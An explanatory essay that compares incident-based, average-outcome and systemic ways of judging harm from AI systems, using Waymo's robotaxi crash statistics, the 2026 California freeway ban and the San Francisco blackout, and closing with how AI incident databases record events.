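# Judging harm from AI systems by incidents, by average outcomes or by system-wide effects

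## Three ways to judge the harm an AI system does

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Seven weeks earlier, Waymo had reported that over some 270 million miles its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had.

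The regulator and Waymo can both be right, because the regulator acted on particular events, while Waymo reported an average for city streets and used a human benchmark that excludes freeways. Neither addresses what might happen to a city if a whole fleet running the same software stopped at once.

People use three different methods to judge harm from AI systems of every kind, from cars to chatbots to hiring software. Incident-based evaluation means judging a system by the particular harmful events that people attribute to it. Outcome comparison means judging it by its expected or average harm against a baseline, either what would have happened without the system or an alternative to it, such as human drivers. Systemic assessment means judging it by its effects on the people, institutions and other systems connected to it, including effects that appear only in combination. People can reach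 opposite verdicts on the same system depending on the method, often because each method uses different facts about it.

### Judging by incidents

An incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm, such as when a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug and a pharmacist catches the mistake. A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so, such as when a tester finds that the chatbot would give the wrong dose when asked.

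Judging harm by incidents means examining individual events. It requires only a reliable account of what happened, whom it hurt and what the system contributed. If a company has claimed that its product cannot do a certain thing, one well-documented instance of the product doing it disproves the claim. Investigating an event can also reveal how the harm came about, which a rate does not show. An investigator can therefore conclude that the system is capable of causing the harm and that somebody should fix it, withdraw it or pay for the damage. Incidents alone do not show how often the harm happens or whether the alternative would have been worse.

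Counting the incidents helps less than one might expect. A raw count, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, mixes up how readily people report harm, how much they use the system, and how often a given amount of use does harm. Their word for the amount of use is exposure, which they define as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Roughly, then:

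recorded incidents = share of incidents reported × exposure × incidents per unit of exposure

Suppose that in one year a system's use doubles, journalists become twice as likely to report its failures, and its makers halve the harm it does per use. The number of recorded incidents would double (2 × 2 × ½), and anyone who looked only at that number would conclude that the system had become more dangerous.

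Some kinds of harm are also more likely to be reported than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, warns that reporting favours acute events that a court or newspaper can take up over harms that are slow, private or have come to seem normal. An incident database is therefore a poor guide to how common different harms are.

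Scoring events one at a time can also understate their combined harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. An assessor might score each image 2 or 3 for severity on its own, but the pattern across millions of them reaches 4 or 5. Each of those images was at least visible and had a victim, whereas cumulative harm in the strict sense builds up from many small effects that nobody would record as incidents. This harm can therefore grow without appearing in incident records.

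### Judging by averages

Outcome comparison starts by dividing incidents by exposure:

rate = incidents ÷ exposure

Where harms differ in seriousness, the evaluator weights each possible outcome i by its probability p and its severity s, and adds up the results:

expected harm = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists this product of probability and consequence as one of four meanings of "risk". In the paper's example, a 1% chance of wrong medical advice is multiplied by an average liability claim of $500,000 to give an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. The example also shows how easy it is to use the wrong probability. The calculation should use the probability of a claim, which is lower than 1% if, as seems likely, much wrong advice never leads to one.

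Judging a system by its average outcomes means averaging over many miles, conversations or decisions, which takes far more data than judging it by incidents. The evaluator has to measure outcomes and exposure in the same way for both the system and the baseline. Cars are an unusually favourable case because their miles are recorded. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) takes its denominator for self-driving cars directly from California's records of autonomous miles. For deepfakes, it instead uses the number of users who had starred the main deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, discounted as the programs age. A rate with that denominator is better than none, but it deserves little weight.

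Rare harms are also hard to compare. Suppose the baseline causes some grave harm once in a million uses. A new system with the same rate still has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of going three million uses without causing it. An evaluator therefore needs roughly three million uses without the harm before claiming, with the usual 95% confidence, that the new system is better. For much rarer harms, the comparison may not produce a result until long after the system is in wide use.

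Where the data exist, judging by average outcomes shows whether a system is less harmful than the baseline, and by roughly how much. A system can pass this test while still hurting people, provided the alternative hurts more. This is a strength of the method, because if human drivers cause more deaths than self-driving cars, a regulator who takes the cars off the road after one vivid crash will cause deaths that no one reports as incidents. But the result depends on the choice of baseline. A medical chatbot may look excellent compared with no doctor and mediocre compared with a competent one, and both comparisons are legitimate for different patients.

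Averaging over people can also hide who bears the harm. Reducing risk for some people may raise it for others, which is called a risk transfer, even as the average improves. The obvious remedy is to break the results down by group, but Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) caution in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that badly designed subgroup analysis produces unreliable findings.

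### Judging by effects on the whole

Systemic assessment examines the AI system together with its users, the institutions that rely on it and the other systems it interacts with. The assessor needs to know who depends on what, which failures share a cause, and how people's behaviour changes over months or years. The conclusion is often conditional ("if this supplier fails, forty hospitals will lose service") or describes a trend.

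The case for working at this level comes from safety engineering, which treats safety as a product of the interactions between machines, people and organisations. Harm can therefore occur even when each component works as intended. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed 257 articles and extracted 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for checking AI systems against ethical principles. About 57% of the measures examined the model and 43% its output, with some overlap. Only a quarter examined the interaction between the output and the user, and few took account of interactions across the system. The search ended in early 2024, so the proportions may have shifted since. Researchers who test only models and outputs will miss harms that arise from these interactions.

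*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) classifies 1,901 AI incidents by the first layer at which harm arose: the system's own behaviour, its use by people, or the wider systems around it, such as labour markets and institutions. It classes harm that exists only in aggregate as systemic. This rule is sensible, but such harm has no single event to bring it to a coder's attention.

The chief weakness of judging systemic harm is that claims are easy to make and hard to refute. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if a man grows lonelier while using a chatbot every evening, his chatbot use may be a cause of his loneliness, a response to it, or both. They argue for more attention to slow harms but also insist that an assessor name an adverse outcome and test its relation to AI use. Without that step, an assessor could condemn almost any widely used technology.

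The term "systemic risk" causes some confusion because it has more than one official meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. It notes that the European Union's AI Act uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The risk that a terrorist builds a pathogen with a model's help would be systemic in the EU's sense, but the report classifies it under malicious use.

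### How an average can hide dependence

If each of 1,000 units, which could be cars, servers or copies of a model, has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a day. This is true whether the units fail independently or share a cause and all fail together, because expected values add up the same way in both cases. Independent failures would usually number close to 10 a day, while a shared cause would produce no failures on about 99% of days and 1,000 on the rest.

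| On a given day | Units fail independently | Units all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 100 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10^2000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that none fails | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |

The standard deviation, which measures how much the number of failures on a typical day differs from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1 for the independent fleet and 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.5 for the dependent fleet. The operator of the independent fleet can expect about 4 to 16 failures on nearly every day and can staff the repair shop accordingly. The operator of the dependent fleet may go months without a failure and then have the whole fleet fail in one day. This is called correlated failure, in which many copies or users of a system fail together because they share a cause.

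The last row of the table matters for evaluation because someone who watches the dependent fleet for 30 days has a 74% chance of seeing no failures, while the independent fleet will have failed about 300 times in the same period. The dependent fleet will probably look perfect on both the incident record and the measured average.

Real fleets lie somewhere between the two extremes, but even a correlation of 0.01 between any two units more than triples the standard deviation, to about 10.

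The two fleets have the same long-run failure rate, but someone who cares only about total damage can still have reason to prefer one, because the damage each failure does usually depends on how many others happen that day. Tow trucks can clear ten stalled cars, but a thousand stalled cars block the tow trucks and ambulances. Suppose, for illustration, that damage grows with the square of the number of failures in a day. The expected damage is then about 110 units a day for the independent fleet (the variance, 9.9, plus the square of the mean, 100) and 10,000 for the dependent one (a 1% chance of 1,000²), or about ninety times as much.

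### Where outcome comparison stands

Comparing average outcomes is distinct from the other two positions. Its advocates, like those who assess system-wide effects, reject judgement by anecdote because a striking case does not show what a system does overall. But they usually add up miles or conversations as if each were independent of the rest, so they miss effects that arise across a fleet of systems that are not independent.

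The formula for expected harm can account for both dependence between failures and congestion. Summing over failures of single units leaves out dependence, but the outcomes can instead be states of the whole fleet, from no failures to all 1,000 units failing. The probabilities then reflect dependence, the severities reflect congestion, and the sum comes to 10,000 when that is the correct figure. This is hard in practice because nobody has seen enough whole-fleet failures to estimate how likely they are.

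The dispute between outcome comparison and systemic assessment is partly about what to count, and better data or models could narrow that disagreement. Data can't settle the other part, which is the ethical question of whether harms to different people can be added together at all, for instance whether enough small losses ever outweigh one death.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Researchers also sort AI harms by cause. They once usually divided them into accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses a system to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain. They added structural causes, meaning the incentives and surroundings that both influence technology and are influenced by it. They test for these by asking whether the risk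 would stay about the same if one person or organisation had behaved differently. They suggest that, for an avalanche, asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on safety for AI at or above roughly human ability, uses a similar test. It calls a harm structural only if changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

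The machine-learning researcher David Krueger went further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" means existential risk. He holds that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He thinks "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen, which excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain, when he thinks the likelier culprit is a fairly ordinary person willing to accept some danger to everyone for a large private gain. Several commenters disagreed about the word "accident". One noted that the commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame, and another thought "structural" was the term that excuses people, since it implies that no one in particular did wrong. They have a point about usage. Krueger later clarified that he objects mainly to treating the two words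 as if they covered every case, which is easier to defend.

None of these causes is tied to a single way of judging harm. When a self-driving Uber killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, showed that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They felt pressure at the time to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The cause was largely structural, and investigators found it by studying a single incident.

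## Robotaxis: fewer injuries, a freeway ban and a stalled fleet

Few AI systems provide as much evidence for all three methods as the robotaxis run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns. Waymo publishes enough about its crashes for an outsider to redo most of its calculations. Regulators have documented its cars' mistakes on freeways, and a power cut in San Francisco showed some of what the fleet does when many cars need help at once.

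### How the cars compare with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's most serious crash category covers crashes that killed or seriously injured anyone, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. It reports 0.01 of these per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates and mileages.

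| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Human benchmark (per million miles) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.10 | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.39 | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.21 | about 58 | 3 |

Waymo's headline figure of "55 fewer" serious crashes comes from the bottom row. The reduction before rounding is 94.82%, so Waymo's three crashes must be 5.18% of what human drivers would have had:

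3 ÷ 0.0518 ≈ 58, and 58 − 3 = 55

The headline figure rests on only three crashes. Waymo measures the uncertainty in its crash rates with the exact Poisson method, which treats crashes as independent events that occur at a steady average rate. The upper limit is the expected count at which three or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the count at which three or more would occur that rarely. For three crashes, the limits are about 0.6 and 8.8. Compared with the human figure of 58, they give a reduction of 85% to 99%. This treats the human figure as exact, which makes little difference because it comes from billions of miles of driving. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. If the comparison is badly wrong, the error is in what Waymo counts or in the benchmark.

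The percentages for single cities are less reliable because they can rest on very few crashes. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than those drivers would still have had none about 15% of the time.

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in each county, leaving out freeways. It then weights local crash rates by the share of its own driving done in each area. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown. The right benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 crashes per million miles, even if most of the city's human drivers drive in the suburbs. The available mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot make the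 same adjustment for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

Crash reporting also differs, because Waymo must tell the federal government about any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury, while human drivers often don't report their crashes. The government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so there are about 1.47 (1 ÷ 0.68) injury crashes for each one reported. Waymo corrects for this only in its broadest category, crashes that cause any injury. There it reports 0.67 crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, an 82% reduction. Without the correction, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%. The 95% figure for serious crashes doesn't depend on this estimate because it includes no correction.

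Waymo's rate counts crashed Waymo vehicles per mile, so a fair comparison also requires counting crashed vehicles per mile for human drivers, not the more familiar crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so using crashes per mile would understate the human rate by nearly half.

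### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's researchers have published their methods in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, and anyone can download the cases and mileage. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports. It found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Waymo's involvement means the study is not an independent check, but it does suggest that the result does not depend on quirks of police data.

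A serious objection to the baseline is that the average human driver includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober friend may want a stricter comparison. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A rough calculation suggests that the baseline matters less than it might seem. If leaving out every impaired or distracted driver halved the benchmark, it would still be about 29 serious crashes against Waymo's three, a 90% reduction. Swiss Re also tried a stricter baseline, human drivers in newer cars, and the reductions fell only to 86% and 90%. For someone who would otherwise take a taxi or an Uber, the natural comparison is with professional drivers, but Waymo says it has found no public data good enough to make it.

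Waymo also keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises this problem in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo combines data from different releases because separating it would leave too few crashes to compare.

Reimer's objection is strongest for serious crashes. A new release as dangerous as human drivers would cause about two serious crashes in its first ten million miles, with a 12% chance of causing none. Someone watching only serious crashes could miss such a dangerous update for weeks. Crashes with any injury would reveal the problem much sooner, because ten million miles would produce about 38 of them at the human rate but only 7 at Waymo's usual rate. Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week, so it could publish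 this comparison for each major release.

The average also combines results that vary widely by type of crash. Waymo reports that its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and that human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. For front-to-rear collisions the reduction is 48%, from 169 to 88, and those 88 make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The totals include crashes regardless of fault, so they do not show how often a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

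### What the record shows about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries, and here the evidence is thinner. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. They took the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate is F deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is roughly e^(−Fn). To have 95% confidence that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, an evaluator needs this chance to be 5% or less when F is the human rate:

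e^(−Fn) = 0.05

n = ln 20 ÷ F = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

By the same reasoning, ruling out a one-in-a-million harm takes about three million uses. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the target, but that doesn't necessarily mean the matter is nearly settled.

But the calculation works only for a fleet with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The Waymo was plainly not to blame, but the human benchmark also includes blameless drivers, so an evaluator cannot exclude the death from Waymo's record alone. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Over Waymo's mileage, a fleet with the national death rate would average about three deaths, and it would have one or none about 21% of the time.

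The 275-million-mile target also fits Waymo only roughly. The national rate counts people killed on every kind of road, including rural highways and freeways, while Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes on city streets. A fair test needs a local benchmark for fatal crashes. Waymo has published one but says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, so it reports deaths only within the broader category of serious crashes.

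That larger category gives some reassurance because it includes fatal crashes. Waymo has had three serious crashes, so at most three were fatal. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Simulations by the manufacturer deserve less weight than miles on the road, but both support the same conclusion. Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do, though the data on deaths alone do not yet prove it.

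In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The crash happened after the June cut-off and outside the five cities in the comparison.

### The freeway ban

Waymo began selling freeway trips in California in November 2025. The following April, its cars started driving into roadworks. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, lists one such event in Phoenix on April 11 and five on April 19. In each, the software failed to recognise signs showing that a freeway ramp was closed. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards,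 failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Those 13 entries happened on only three dates, which is a small example of correlated failure. When the software misreads a closure, the next Waymo to arrive is likely to misread it too.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and recalled 3,871 vehicles by sending them new software. The update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave these zones priority over other freeway hazards and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible one. Every driverless vehicle had the update by June 29, and freeway service was returning by late July, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

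The cars then began entering closed lanes again. The next recall papers, described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), list eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate episode, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

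California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed its freeway ban on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV's spokesperson, who pointed to "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. He stressed that the latest cases came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has fixed the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that Waymo went further than the order and suspended driverless freeway rides in every market, its second halt of the year.

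On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a Waymo had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on November 6. At the end of November, it had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem and was keeping the cars off freeways.

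Waymo replied that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This is relevant but weak evidence that such events are harmless. If each entry had a 24% chance of hurting someone, there would still be a 5% chance that eleven entries caused no injuries. The real risk is probably much lower than 24%, but eleven entries without an injury are too few to establish that, especially when several cars entered the same closure and met the same conditions.

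The incidents show that the June repair did not work well enough. Waymo had told the regulator that its update addressed the defect, but the same kind of error recurred within months. A crash rate averaged over hundreds of millions of miles would probably never have revealed this, because none of the incidents involved a crash.

Failed repairs may also be a wider problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier defect that let Waymos stop for school buses but set off again while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had failed, because most of the recorded violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. The defects involve different manoeuvres, so one bad repair does not prove that another was bad, but together they give a regulator good reason to ask for evidence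 of a fix before lifting a restriction.

The incidents cannot show how Waymo compares with human drivers on freeways. An evaluator would need to know how many miles the cars drove there, how many closures they met and how often human drivers enter the same closures by mistake. The published comparison excludes freeways because, Waymo says, its cars have driven too few miles there for a meaningful result. The company plans to report on freeways separately later.

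The two verdicts therefore concern different roads, and the California order fits this division fairly well. It stopped freeway driving, for which there was evidence of a recurring defect and no published evidence of a lower crash rate. Waymo continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, where the comparative evidence is strong.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. That evening, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that delays in answering requests had added to congestion on already jammed streets. Videos of stopped cars spread on social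 media, Paoletto notes.

A queue like this can grow long even when requests only slightly exceed capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary evening five requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a blackout raises that to 24, the backlog grows by four a minute. After half an hour 120 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait six minutes in the road, even though each request is as easy to answer as before and each car is following its instructions.

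The evening probably looks good by the success rate per crossing, and it barely affects the crash rate, because Waymo's comparison includes a stalled car only if something hits it. If a stalled Waymo causes one human driver to swerve into another, the company may have to report that crash to the federal government, but it leaves the crash out of its comparison because police data do not include vehicles that nothing touched. This is a reasonable way to keep the two sides of the comparison consistent, but it means that neither side counts crashes that a vehicle causes without contact. The comparison also leaves out an ambulance stuck behind a stalled car, because that is not a crash.

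The known harm from the blackout is congestion, which is mild compared with the 55 serious crashes avoided. Human drivers also handle dead signals badly. A longer or wider failure is more worrying. An earthquake, for example, could cut power and mobile networks just when fire crews most need clear streets. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, raised this concern before the blackout in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They described an incident in 2023 when robotaxis were stranded in San Francisco, which people attributed to a concert in another part of the city overloading the mobile network. They asked what would happen if a natural disaster knocked out communications or traffic signals.

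Shared software also has an advantage, because Waymo can update its whole fleet at once, whereas a human driver who learns how to handle a dead signal doesn't teach other drivers. Waymo updated all its driverless cars for construction zones in about two weeks in June, but the later incidents show that a fleet-wide update can still be inadequate.

### Why "safer than a human driver" may not be enough

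Engineers say a new vehicle has a positive risk balance when it causes less harm overall than the driving it replaces. This test makes a comparison of outcomes the standard for approval. Koopman and Widen say that Waymo and its former rival Cruise both relied mainly on this test when they told the public their cars were safe. Koopman and Widen object to it partly because a comparable human baseline is hard to find. Waymo's later data weaken that objection for injuries on surface streets. Their other objections would apply even with a perfect baseline.

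The first is risk transfer. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated car that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. For example, total deaths might fall from 100 to 50 while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 40. The car would pass a test of positive risk balance, but many people would still reject it. Crash data cannot settle whether they would be right, because that is a question about fairness.

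However, the data show no such transfer to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, which is strong evidence in Waymo's favour. On surface streets, Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. It also reports 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists than human drivers would have had.

The effect on emergency workers is harder to judge. A robotaxi that is unsure what to do may stop in its lane, which lowers its own risk of a crash but may block a fire engine. Koopman and Widen cite 55 reports of robotaxis interfering with San Francisco's emergency responders, and the fire department's reports later brought the total to 74. None definitively showed that the interference had hurt anyone. The reports are evidence of a real problem, but its size is unknown because there is no count of emergency calls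 or robotaxi miles to compare them with.

The same weakness affects one of Koopman and Widen's more striking examples. Eleven of the 74 reports came from around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district, which they take as a sign that the area bears an unequal share of the risk. They also say that it is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls. More calls mean more chances for a robotaxi to get in the way, so the eleven reports might reflect the number of calls, an unusually high risk per call, or both. It may still be unfair to test cars in a district where obstruction could do the most damage, even if the risk per call is not unusually high.

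Koopman and Widen also worry that robotaxis will draw passengers away from buses and trains. Public transport is far safer than driving, so moving its passengers into robotaxis that are only as safe as human drivers would increase deaths. Falling ticket sales could then weaken the service for the remaining passengers.

A related worry is that robotaxis will increase the total amount of driving. Waymo says that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out its safety gains, but it miscalculates. If its cars cause 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they could drive about 5.6 times as far as the human drivers they replace (1 ÷ 0.18) before causing as many. The safety case is therefore stronger than Waymo claims for riders who would otherwise have gone by car.

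For riders who would have taken a bus, the human driver is the wrong baseline. Suppose that bus travel causes no injuries at all, which favours the critics. Let t be the share of Waymo's miles that replace bus trips, or that replace nothing because the car is driving empty. Per mile driven, Waymo then removes (1 − t) of the human injury rate and adds 0.18 of it. It does net good as long as

1 − t > 0.18, or t < 0.82

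Waymo should therefore still reduce injuries on city streets unless more than four-fifths of its miles replace harmless trips or no trip at all. The objection was sound for a robotaxi that only matched human drivers, but it loses most of its direct force at the crash rates Waymo now reports. The damage to public transport remains, and crash rates don't measure it.

### A definition of safety with more than one test

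Koopman and Widen think the problem starts with how engineers define safety. The main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, ISO 26262, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and traces hazards to malfunctions. But a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine because its designers programmed it to stop when uncertain has not obviously malfunctioned. Two later standards cover more, though Koopman and Widen consider them incomplete too. ISO 21448 adds hazards that come from incomplete requirements or technical limits, and UL 4600 adds losses such as damage to property and the environment.

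| Term | ISO 26262 | Koopman and Widen |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No unreasonable risk | All safety constraints met, with a safety case to show it |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Probability of a loss or pattern of losses, and its importance to the people with a stake in it |
| Harm or loss | Injury to people | Any adverse outcome, including damage to property, animals, the environment and society |

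A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders place on the system's risk or on some other aspect of it. One constraint might be a positive risk balance. Another might require a car to leave the travel lanes when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, even if the software detects no danger of a collision. A third might keep robotaxis off a street where one is already stuck, which would reduce mass strandings like those in San Francisco.

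This is practical because designers can turn the concern into a rule for the car without having to predict every effect a blocked street might have on a city. A tester can then check whether the car obeys the rule. The definition also explicitly covers correlated failures, since it lets a pattern of losses matter more than the sum of the individual losses.

Koopman and Widen accept that obeying such a rule may sometimes increase total harm. In their example, a car that rolls slowly through stop signs might reduce rear-end collisions and even improve safety overall. They think people would still see this as an unreasonable risk, because a company would be automating a breach of traffic law. They may well be right about how people would react, but the example is less convincing as an argument about safety, since it would be odd to call a car safer for obeying a rule that leads to more injuries.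 It might be more accurate to call such a rule legal or ethical, and then ask how many extra injuries are acceptable for the sake of obeying it.

The proposal is also vague about who sets the constraints. Fire crews, pedestrians, bus passengers and robotaxi customers all have a stake, and their demands may conflict. With enough constraints, almost any new vehicle would fail, while human drivers would continue to drive despite making every type of mistake on Koopman and Widen's list. Koopman and Widen reduce this danger by asking for constraints that would also apply to human drivers, but they don't say what to do when two constraints conflict.

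### The cost of waiting

While a safer car is kept off the road, people keep driving more dangerous ones. Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves modelled the effect of such delays in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of possible futures, earlier introduction generally saved more lives, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over 30 years. This is because the cars prevent some deaths from the start, and experience on the road can help developers improve them sooner.

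Waymo's data suggest that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes over 271.3 million miles than average human drivers would have had. If a city took Waymo off its surface streets and average human drivers covered the same distance, it should expect about one extra serious crash for every five million miles. Anyone who wants to remove the cars because of a stalled fleet or a frightening video should also have to count the victims of those extra crashes.

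The argument is limited because RAND's model assumes that the cars are already safer on average, which an evaluator has to establish for each kind of road. The model also addresses whether to allow a technology at all, while many of Koopman and Widen's constraints would only change how the cars behave. For example, Waymo can hire more remote staff, or make its cars less dependent on them in a blackout, while keeping the cars on the road. A badly handled failure could also damage public trust and delay the technology for longer than a cautious introduction would. Reimer told Sataua that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. That is plausible as a forecast of what the public will demand, but making it a condition for allowing the cars would lead to more deaths on any road where they are already somewhat safer.

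The freeway ban sends some passengers to human drivers and others onto slower surface routes, and either could raise their risk of injury. It also protects road workers from a defect that Waymo has tried and failed to repair. Until Waymo publishes its freeway crashes and mileage alongside a human benchmark for the same roads, nobody can say whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes.

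## AI incident databases and incident-reporting laws

Outsiders can check Waymo's claims because the company must report its crashes to the government and chooses to publish its mileage. Makers of chatbots, face-recognition software and hiring tools rarely release comparable data. Most of what the public knows about the harm these systems do comes from databases that researchers and volunteers compile from news stories. A few governments now also require developers to report some incidents.

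Databases and laws both need a definition of an incident, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on one as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Other definitions leave them out, and much of the argument about reporting laws is about whether to include them.

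### How a news story becomes a database entry

Human editors run the AI Incident Database, and anyone can submit a story to it. By about mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across.

An editor then applies the rules in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). The editor saves the story as a "report" and looks for an existing entry on the same event. If one exists, the editor adds the report to it, so news of a later lawsuit or recall becomes further evidence, not a new incident. Otherwise, the editor checks that the story describes a specific event, that an AI system was involved, that the system helped cause the event, that the event did harm or nearly did, and that at least one source supports the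 essential facts. The test for causation is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A story that meets these criteria gets a number, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the developer, the deployer, the system and the people harmed.

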